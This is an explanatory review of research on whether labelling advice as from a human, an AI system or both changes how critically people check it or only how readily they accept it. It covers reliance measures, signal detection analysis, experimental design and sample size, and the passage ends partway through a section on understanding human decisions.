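# How labelling advice as human, algorithmic or hybrid affects how critically people evaluate it

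## Source labels, hybrid decisions and critical evaluation

A source label accompanies a piece of advice and identifies its source as a person, an algorithm, or both together. Researchers in psychology, medicine and software design study these labels because changing the label can change how people respond to the same advice.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a study of 2,280 people by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic whenever its label mentioned AI. The comparison was nearly the same as showing patients the same paragraph of advice about acid reflux, labelled "doctor", "AI" or "AI, reviewed by a doctor".

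People may rate advice lower for different reasons. One patient sees "AI", checks the advice against the medicine's leaflet and ends up doubtful. Another sees "AI" and stops reading. Both give the same rating, so the rating alone cannot be used to tell whether the label changed how carefully they examined the advice or only how welcome it was. The difference matters most when the advice contains a mistake. A careful reader has some chance of catching it, while a reader who merely dislikes the source will reject good advice along with bad.

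### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and discrimination

People use "trusting" advice to mean several different things. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust in the strict sense as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They treat trust as the attitude step in a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

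Reliance, the last step in that chain, means acting on the advice, such as by taking the tablet, cancelling the appointment or moving one's own estimate towards the one on the screen. Many other factors can affect whether an attitude leads to action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited teaching assistants and instructors with more knowledge than AI systems, yet turned to the AI more because social barriers made it harder to ask a person. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, warns that researchers who use only a trust questionnaire may wrongly conclude that people will rely on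 a system, or that they won't.

Scrutiny is the effort a reader puts into checking, such as rereading, looking up a figure or working through the reasoning. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use proxies, the simplest of which is time. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people spent on identical comments under different labels, and separately measured whether they noticed bad reasoning and how much they trusted the writer. Time is a crude proxy, though, because total time can miss shifts in attention. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a label beside a picture of a face changed how viewers divided their looking time without lengthening it.

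People evaluate advice successfully when they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which is called discrimination. Scrutiny may help them do this but doesn't guarantee it. A patient with no medical training can study a paragraph for ten minutes and miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist would notice immediately.

A change in readers' general willingness to accept advice is easy to mistake for a change in discrimination, their ability to tell sound advice from flawed advice. Suppose a reader sees ten sound pieces of advice and ten flawed ones. Under a "doctor" label, the reader accepts eight of the sound pieces and four of the flawed ones. Under an "AI" label, the reader accepts six and two. The reader rejects more flawed advice under the "AI" label but also more sound advice, and the gap between sound and flawed pieces accepted is four in both cases. The labels therefore differ in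 response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice. If the reader had accepted eight and two under the "AI" label, that label would have been associated with better discrimination. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that the usual measures of accuracy and of agreement with an AI system can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require before they accept something.

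*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, news headlines and hotel reviews with advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted a person's own first answer, the person switched in 34% of cases where the advice was right and in about 20% of cases where it was wrong. People therefore distinguished good advice from bad somewhat, though not much, and strongly favoured their own first answers.

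Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition of appropriate reliance in which a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. They also point out that when a system is nearly always correct, people who accept all its advice will perform well without exercising any judgement, and the results will look fine until the system fails. Their search for studies of appropriate reliance returned 729 results, of which 22 met their criteria. One criterion was that the study measure reliance by what people did.

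### How people and algorithms share a decision

"Hybrid" covers arrangements in which the human's role varies widely. In the most familiar one, a person decides with an algorithm's input. For example, a dermatologist looks at a mole, sees the software's estimate and then decides. Berger and colleagues describe this as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. Nothing happens until the person decides, and that person alone must sort good advice from bad.

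Alternatively, the algorithm writes a draft and a person reviews it. This is the patient's third label, which Reis and colleagues worded as "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". The reviewer makes the final decision here too, but starts from a finished text, and approving it takes less work than changing it. Both arrangements count as having a human in the loop, meaning that someone can check, change or reject the output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for a person who approves each decision.

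A person may instead only monitor a system that acts by default, with the option to step in. Writers on automation call this having a human "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes watching in real time, where the overseer can intervene at once, from reviewing logs or audits later. The difference is large for our patient, because a doctor who reads last week's logs may correct the system but can't take back a paragraph the patient has already acted on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Under that arrangement, perhaps no human has looked at the patient's paragraph.

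Finally, the human and machine judgements can stay separate until a rule combines them. The rule can be a simple average, so if a doctor estimates a risk at 20% and the software estimates it at 30%, the combined estimate is 25%. In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh call this kind of arrangement aggregated decision making. They distinguish it from sequential arrangements, where the output of one side becomes the input of the other.

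Berger and colleagues studied a rule for settling disagreements in yes-or-no judgements, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this rule with existing records of human judgements and found it more accurate than human decisions made with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The rule was less accurate than decisions made with AI advice when the AI was wrong, but more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. People using this rule need to be good at judging the case, but they don't need to be good at judging advice.

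### Receiving a hybrid decision and taking part in one

When advice is labelled "AI, reviewed by a doctor", the doctor participates in the hybrid decision and the patient only receives it. The same system can therefore raise separate questions about how critically each of them evaluates the advice.

In some experiments, participants only receive the result. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, showed Dutch adults results from an imaginary app, with or without a dermatologist's supervision, and asked how much they trusted the result and what they would do next about the mole. In other experiments, participants are the human part of a hybrid decision. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had people predict American pupils' maths test scores with the help of an estimate from either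 a statistical model or another person. Some participants handed the prediction over completely, while others acted as the human in the loop and could adjust the estimate before submitting it.

People who receive advice with a hybrid label are told that someone else has reviewed it, so it may be quite reasonable for them to check it less. A reviewer who checks less for the same reason has misunderstood the job, because the label refers to their own work. Evidence that a hybrid label reassures patients is therefore of little use for judging whether the doctor catches errors.

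*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* distinguishes overseers who judge independently of the system from those whose judgement is partly shaped by its display. A doctor who reads the system's draft before thinking about the case is closer to the second kind, but the label "reviewed by a doctor" could describe either.

### True, false and vague labels

In the study by Reis and colleagues, only the hybrid label matched the real origin of the advice. ChatGPT drafted every answer, and a physician then edited it, added information and checked it for medical accuracy. Participants learned this only afterwards.

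Readers can seldom correct a false label from the text alone. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at identifying the source of psychological advice, and they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. Readers may also fail to take in the label. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues asked participants to name the stated source, and 9.4% got it wrong. The researchers excluded those participants from the analysis, which a platform can't do with users who miss a label.

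Vague labels are harder to challenge because the people using them can defend them as true. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take "human in the loop" as their main example. A typical definition requires only human input "at some level", which would cover both a doctor who rewrites each answer and an official who glances at a monthly summary. They model the term "humanwashing" on "greenwashing", and they see a legal incentive for the practice. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can benefit from placing a human somewhere in the process. They advise asking what the human does and what evidence there is that it has any effect.

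Experimenters often use false labels on purpose, because with accurate ones they could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, kept the facts, figures and recommendation of each piece of advice constant and varied only its style. Readers who saw no label still rated the style of a certified financial planner above that of an AI assistant on eight of ten measures. An experiment that compared a planner's own prose labelled "expert" with a chatbot's labelled "AI" therefore could not show how much of the difference in ratings came from the labels.

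In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues used the usual method for isolating the effect of a source label. They presented the average answers of about 50 people to one group as human advice and to another as AI advice, and told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. Only the stated source and a small icon differed, so any difference in response had to come from those.

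Using identical content isolates the effect of the label. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot may give better or worse advice than the doctor it replaces, so readers may be right to weigh the two differently. The content also has to include some errors if the experiment is to measure how well readers tell good advice from bad. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a physician had checked every answer, so there were no known errors for a careful reader to catch.

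### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Discounting an algorithm because it has a poor record is sensible and doesn't count as aversion. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, uses the terms differently. There, "aversion" is reluctance to hand a decision over to a machine, and "appreciation" is a preference for its advice. In that sense, the same person can show both, by welcoming software as an adviser but refusing to let it decide.

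Automation bias means accepting automated output without enough checking. It leads people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Researchers judge it by whether the output was correct, without comparing the system to a human adviser. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

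## How to tell whether a label changes scrutiny or only acceptance

When people follow advice less often under one label than another, they may be checking it more carefully, or they may be less willing to accept advice of any quality. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if some of the advice is wrong and they know which. Several common measures don't take into account whether the advice was correct.

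### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually run a judge-advisor experiment, in which a person gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. If the advice matches the initial answer, the possible movement is 0 and the weight is undefined. A group average of 0.5 can be misleading, because it could come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice or from half the group adopting it and the other half ignoring it.

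The weight of advice doesn't depend on the correct answer. If someone moves from 100 to 120 after being advised 140, the weight is 0.5. That move cuts their error from 30 to 10 if the correct answer is 130, but raises it from 10 to 30 if the correct answer is 90. So if an experiment contains only good advice and a label lowers the average weight from 0.5 to 0.3, we can tell that people used the advice less, but not whether they would have caught a mistake.

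Researchers can tell whether a label changes scrutiny or only acceptance by including both good and bad advice and calculating separately how much weight people give each. A label that lowers the weight of bad advice but not of good advice has made people more selective. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies this reasoning to choices on a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. It sorted the choices into plans the AI mentioned, plans within one space of those, and all others, then tested whether the effect of AI advice on people's choices depended on the advice's quality. In one comparison, the shift towards neighbouring plans depended on quality, with an odds ratio of 6.64. Recording only whether people adopted the AI's exact plan would have missed this.

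### Accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice

For decisions with two options, such as whether a mole needs a biopsy, a person either accepts the advice or rejects it. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Berger and colleagues combine the two rates using signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people separate a signal from noise:

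d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Discrimination, d', is zero when people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias, c, is negative when people lean towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

The sign of c depends on what a researcher counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts correcting an error as a hit. This choice doesn't change d', but it means that a positive c indicates a lean towards accepting.

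This example has 100 cases with two options each, and the advice is right in 75 of them. Readers who reject the advice choose the other option, so they get the case right whenever they reject wrong advice. The table compares readers who see no label with readers who see one of two imaginary labels.

| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Correct decisions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
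| No label: accept 80% of all advice | 60 | 20 | 65 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Label A: accept 60% of all advice | 45 | 15 | 55 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Label B: accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice | 60 | 15 | 70 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Both labels lead readers to reject ten pieces of wrong advice instead of five, but only label B helps them tell right advice from wrong. Label A also leads them to reject 15 more pieces of right advice, so they make ten fewer correct decisions overall. A researcher who counted only the errors caught would rate the two labels equally.

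Accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the accuracy to expect from people who can't tell right advice from wrong. If q is the share of advice that is right and A the share that people accept, it is:

expected accuracy = A × q + (1 − A) × (1 − q)

When the advice is right 75% of the time, every ten-point rise in acceptance adds five correct decisions per hundred. A label that raised acceptance from 80% to 100% would therefore raise accuracy from 65% to 75%, even if nobody noticed an error. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, the same label would lower accuracy from 44% to 40%.

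Accepting everything also beats label B, by 75 correct answers to 70. Readers under label B accept 80% of the right advice, which loses them 15 correct answers. To do better than accepting everything, they would have to reject more than 15 of the 25 wrong pieces, but they reject only ten. When advice is usually right, people who are better at telling right advice from wrong can therefore still get fewer answers correct than if they had accepted all of it.

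How willing people should be to accept advice depends on how much harm mistakes do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold for rejecting advice, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong advice by the relative stakes of the two kinds of mistake. When advice is right three times as often as it is wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, a reader should reject it only if the warning signs are at least three times as likely to appear in wrong advice as in right advice. If following a wrong dose is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, and we count only the harm from mistakes, the threshold falls from 3 to 0.3. A label that changes only c, the measure of how readily people accept advice, may therefore be useful even though it doesn't make anyone better at spotting errors.

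### When the person and the adviser first disagree

People can have a high d' without reading the advice. In a two-option task, the answers of someone who ignores every recommendation and is right 70% of the time on their own will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. This gives a d' of about 1.05, which reflects only their skill at the task.

Berger and colleagues calculate H and F only for cases where the person's initial answer differs from the advice, because an answer the person had already chosen doesn't show whether they relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases of initial agreement for the same reason.

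Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for the remaining cases:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the advice, out of those where they were first wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their answer, out of those where they were first right and the advice was wrong.

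In a two-option task, relative AI reliance equals H, and relative self-reliance equals 1 − F. An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why researchers need both figures. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. In the group that saw no explanation of the verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Putting those averages into the formula gives a d' of about 0.04.

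A large improvement in one measure can come with a similarly large decline in the other. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a panel of three AI systems. Relative AI reliance was 0.90 when the panel was unanimous and 0.46 when it split two to one, while relative self-reliance was 0.21 and 0.60 respectively. The difference was mostly in acceptance, since participants were 44 percentage points more likely to switch to right advice when the panel was unanimous, but also 39 points more likely to switch to wrong advice.

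The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues, 34% for right advice and about 20% for wrong, correspond to a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Berger and colleagues also built a model of how much accuracy people lose through weak discrimination and through the lean towards their own answers. If p is the person's own accuracy and q the AI's, then:

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

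The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person correctly rejects wrong advice, and where the person correctly switches to the AI's answer. The model assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. In one of the ten datasets, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87% of the time. With the pooled acceptance rates, the formula gives an accuracy of about 64%. Moving c to zero and leaving d' unchanged raises it to about 73%. In such a setting, a label that made people more accepting would make their answers considerably more accurate without improving their judgement of advice. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether advice or the tie-breaking rule would be more accurate.

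Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for an initial answer may anchor on it, and that many real decisions have no such step. A patient reading about acid reflux, for example, doesn't usually write down a diagnosis first. Having to commit to an answer may also make people think harder about the case than they otherwise would, which could hide any effect of the label on scrutiny.

Researchers can avoid asking for two answers in a row in two ways. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had participants classify images without advice in one session and the same images with advice in another, at least a day later in the laboratory version. This let them compare each person's answers with and without advice. Researchers can also estimate the initial answers from a separate group that sees no advice, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets. This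 works for group averages but can't show whether a particular person changed their mind.

Researchers are far from agreeing on which measures to report. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. A study that reports over-reliance without under-reliance can't distinguish a label that changes scrutiny from one that changes only acceptance.

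### An experiment in which people mostly agreed more often

A recent experiment shows how an apparent improvement can be mostly a change in acceptance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system, which was right for 12 and wrong for 4. The plainest version of the advice gave only an overall verdict. Other versions added a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both.

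Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the plainest version to 66.9% in the richest. Participants accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%). For each extra percentage point of right advice they accepted, they accepted about 0.88 points more of the wrong advice. If acceptance of both had risen equally, that figure would have been exactly 1. The signal detection measure d', which reflects how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38. The measure c, which is lower when people are more inclined to accept advice, fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. Accepting more advice improved accuracy because the advice was right three times out of four.

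Revealing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they matched. It then raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement did not indicate better advice, but participants treated it as confirmation.

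These participants gave no initial answer, so their acceptance rates partly reflect their own knowledge of cars. Because Mishra and colleagues assigned people to versions at random, this knowledge should be about equal across the groups, and the comparison between versions still holds. The experiment did not vary the source of the advice, but the same analysis would apply to the labels "AI" and "AI, reviewed by a doctor".

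### Designing a sound test of a label

A test needs identical content under every label, for the reasons given in the previous section, random assignment of people to labels, and a group that sees no label. Suppose people accept 80% of advice labelled "doctor" and 60% of the same advice labelled "AI". If people who see no label accept 80%, the "AI" label has lowered acceptance. If they accept 60%, the "doctor" label has raised it. Someone deciding whether to add a label needs to know which happened. A test of a hybrid label should also include the human and algorithm labels, to show whether the hybrid label's effect differs from theirs.

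Participants must be able to find the errors in the advice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can recognise, from random ones, which don't. If participants can't detect an error, the label can't help them, and the test will show no effect on scrutiny. Right and wrong advice should also match in length, tone and confidence, so that participants can't tell them apart by style.

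It is harder to choose how many errors to include. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, half the verdicts shown were wrong, although the underlying system was right 86% of the time. This provided more cases of wrong advice per person, but made the adviser seem much less accurate than the real system. Mishra and colleagues kept the share of errors at a quarter, which left four errors per person.

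Participants also need a reason to check the advice. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment. Peters and Scharlau gave the three best performers in the laboratory €40 each. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone a fixed £2.50, so participants lost no money by accepting the advice unchecked. A label might increase scrutiny among people with something to lose but have no effect on people who just want to finish a survey. Expertise may matter too, but 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used laypeople.

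At the end of the study, researchers should ask participants who gave the advice and, separately, whether they believed the label. Someone may remember that the advice was labelled "reviewed by a doctor" but think this was untrue. Leaving out everyone who fails these checks can bias the comparison, because more people will be excluded from a group whose label is easy to forget, and they will probably be the less attentive ones. It is safer to report the results first for everyone assigned to each label, then for those who noticed and believed it.

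Researchers should preregister the test by publishing the hypotheses, main measure, exclusions and analysis plan before collecting data. They can choose among accuracy, agreement, switching, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and d', and at least one of these measures is likely to make a label look good by chance. Mishra and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the separate verdicts would help most when they conflicted, so readers can see that the result was in the opposite direction.

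### Measuring scrutiny directly

The measures so far concern decisions. A label might change how much people check the advice without changing what they decide, or the reverse. Researchers can test this by recording what people do while they read.

People may spend longer reading advice because they are checking it, because the wording confuses them, or because they have looked away. The design of an experiment can also distort reading times. Mishra and colleagues made participants view each listing for at least 20 seconds to discourage careless answers, but this minimum hides any difference among people who would have moved on sooner. Tsuchiya and Baba made participants identify which features each AI system had highlighted before they could continue. This confirms that participants read the advice, but it also makes them read it even if a label would have led them to skip it.

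Recording whether people open a source is a closer measure of checking. A researcher can put a link to the medicine's leaflet beside the advice and log who opens it. But opening the leaflet doesn't prove that someone read it, and a pharmacist may not need it. The link may also prompt checks that people would never make on an ordinary website. If every group has the same link, the comparison between labels remains fair, but the study will probably overestimate how much people normally check. Logs are still useful. Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, so they couldn't tell whether people ignored a conflict or never saw it.

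Researchers can also count how often people request evidence or use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with their use of its explanations and of the underlying evidence. People who reported more reliance followed the advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), used the explanations somewhat more (0.26) and used the underlying evidence less. It therefore matters whether people consult the system's explanation of its answer or the evidence behind it. The correlation between evidence use and lower reliance doesn't establish whether doubtful people look for evidence or whether evidence makes people doubtful.

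These measures are more informative when researchers combine them with the quality of the advice. If a label leads people to open the leaflet more often but their d' stays the same, they are doing more work for no benefit. If they open it more often and reject more wrong advice but no more right advice, the extra checking is a plausible explanation. To confirm this, researchers could remove the leaflet for a random half of participants and see whether the label's advantage disappears.

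### How many participants a test needs

For a rating such as trust, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(z1 + z2)² / d²

Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and is unrelated to d'. The value z1 depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% level. The value z2 depends on power, the probability of detecting a real difference, and is 1.645 for 95% power and 0.84 for 80%. With d at 0.27 and power at 95%, n is about 350 per group, as in the design Reis and colleagues used.

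Acceptance is a yes-or-no outcome, so the calculation uses proportions. Suppose a label lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 70%, and each person judges one piece of advice. The number per group is then:

n = (z1 + z2)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)²

At 80% power, this requires about 290 people per group, or 580 for one label and a comparison group. But such a test can't distinguish label A from label B, because it includes no correct advice.

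To show that a label reduces acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice, researchers have to compare the two changes. This comparison involves four cells, one for each combination of label and advice quality, and the random variation in all four adds up. If acceptance of right advice stays at 80%, the sum in the square brackets grows from 0.37 to 0.69, and the test needs about 540 people per cell, or about 2,170 in total, nearly four times as many as before. A test that compares all three source labels with no label has eight cells and needs about 4,300 people. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of appropriate reliance recruited 309 people on average.

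Showing that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong requires directly comparing the effects on acceptance of each. A significant effect on only one is not enough. In the car-price experiment, explanations significantly raised acceptance of right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, and had no significant effect on acceptance of wrong advice. But when Mishra and colleagues compared the two effects directly, the difference was not significant (p of about 0.4), so they did not claim that explanations had improved discrimination.

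A successful comparison shows only that acceptance fell more for wrong advice than for right advice. To claim that acceptance of right advice did not fall meaningfully, researchers have to decide in advance how large a fall they would tolerate. Ruling out a fall of more than five percentage points from 80% acceptance takes about 790 people per group, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

Giving each person several cases reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If everyone judges four pieces of wrong advice and the correlation between a person's decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 94 people instead of 290.

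With so few cases per person, however, individual rates of 0% or 100% are common, and z is infinite for both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of cases, so a person who accepts none of four wrong pieces of advice gets a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%. Peters and Scharlau also estimated all participants' values together in a Bayesian model, which accounts for the greater uncertainty about wrong advice when there are fewer examples of it.

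Adding participants can't make up for testing too few cases. In the car-price experiment, results varied a great deal between listings but hardly at all between participants, and only 16 of the 64 listings carried wrong advice. If a few of those errors were easy to spot, thousands of extra participants would have spotted them too, and the result might not carry over to other errors.

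## What people infer from a human, algorithmic or hybrid label

Readers learn from a source label who or what produced the advice, and they infer the rest. A patient with acid reflux who sees the label "AI" may infer how often such advice is right, what kinds of mistakes it contains or who will be held responsible for them. Any of these inferences could change how much the patient trusts the advice, but they lead to different predictions about what the patient will check.

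### How often the source is right

A patient who thinks doctors are right more often than AI systems has a reason to follow advice more readily when it is labelled as a doctor's, even if the text is the same. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels and attributed any difference in response to what those people inferred about the source.

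Expected accuracy should also affect checking. If looking something up in the medicine's leaflet takes two minutes and catches half of all errors, a reader who expects a quarter of the advice to be wrong can expect to catch one error per 16 minutes of checking. A reader who expects only 5% to be wrong can expect to catch one per 80 minutes. A label that raises expected accuracy should therefore increase trust and reduce checking. It should also lead readers to ignore some warning signs they would otherwise have acted on. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, the first reader should reject advice when a warning sign is more than 3 times as likely to appear in wrong advice as in correct advice. For the second reader, the threshold is 19 times.

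People seem to infer more than accuracy from a label. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, defend experiments in which people preferred a human provider of medical care to an equally accurate AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of these experiments and pointed out that the preference reversed when the AI was more accurate. Average ratings then ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher ratings favoured the AI. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI, only that people favoured a more accurate provider less strongly when it was an AI than when it was another human. The two sides agree on the data, which suggest that accuracy matters a great deal but that the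 AI label itself makes people less favourable to a provider.

### Objective machines and suitable tasks

*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (Oh and Park, 2022) defines the machine heuristic as the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and trustworthy than humans. "Objective" has a fairly narrow meaning here. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes mechanical objectivity as producing outcomes by standardised rules, without personal judgement. A dose calculator can be objective in this sense and still give the wrong dose every time if someone entered the wrong conversion factor.

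Readers who use the heuristic should worry less about bias and arithmetic errors, but not necessarily about missing context. Researchers could test this by giving people advice that contains arithmetic errors and leaves out relevant context. If readers missed more of the arithmetic errors when the advice was labelled "AI", but noticed the missing context as often as before, that would support the idea that they use the heuristic. If they missed more of both, the result could be explained just as well by readers expecting AI advice to be more accurate in general.

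Oh and Park showed 89 people a list of 14 recommended videos, half of which broke YouTube's guidelines, and attributed the list to either AI or a human editor. People rated the recommendations higher when they were attributed to AI (4.18 on a seven-point scale) than when they were attributed to a human editor (3.62). Oh and Park conclude that people accept automated recommendations without verifying them, but their questionnaire asked about satisfaction and usefulness, not whether people had noticed the videos that broke the guidelines. Contrary to Oh and Park's prediction, people with more trust in machines rated the AI-attributed list lower, perhaps because they had expected better.

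The machine heuristic may also be weaker for chatbots than for older systems. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot, which was labelled as AI for some and as a human for others. They expected the AI label to be more persuasive, partly because a machine would seem neutral. But on average people rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral than the human-labelled one, and their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label. Among people who saw the AI label, those who endorsed the heuristic more strongly found the chatbot more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). However, Ballot and colleagues measured the heuristic after the debate, so being persuaded may have made people think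 better of machines.

People also have beliefs about which tasks suit a machine. Logg and colleagues suggest that these beliefs depend partly on history, since most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from computer models, which have been used for decades, but fashion advice from an algorithm is still unfamiliar. If so, an "AI" label should raise trust and reduce checking for forecasts, and do the opposite for fashion advice. If the label had the same effect on every task, that would be evidence against this explanation.

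### Whether the source considers the reader's own case

Longoni and colleagues attribute resistance to medical AI to uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will overlook what is particular to a patient. In their experiments, the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when participants judged care for somebody else.

The prediction for scrutiny is that a patient who takes a blood thinner and reads advice labelled "AI" would look for any mention of blood thinners. That patient would be more likely to catch advice that ignores their circumstances, but no more likely to catch a dose that is wrong for everyone. The experiments can't confirm this, because they measured choices between providers and willingness to pay, not how people read advice. If the prediction is correct, adding "personalised" to a label could remove a doubt that would have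 led to a useful check.

### The feeling of understanding a human decision

People often object that they can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, yet they tend to feel that they can see how a judge or a radiologist does, even though they can't. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people to rate their understanding of a decision process from 1 to 7, some straight away and others after explaining the process in detail.

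| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

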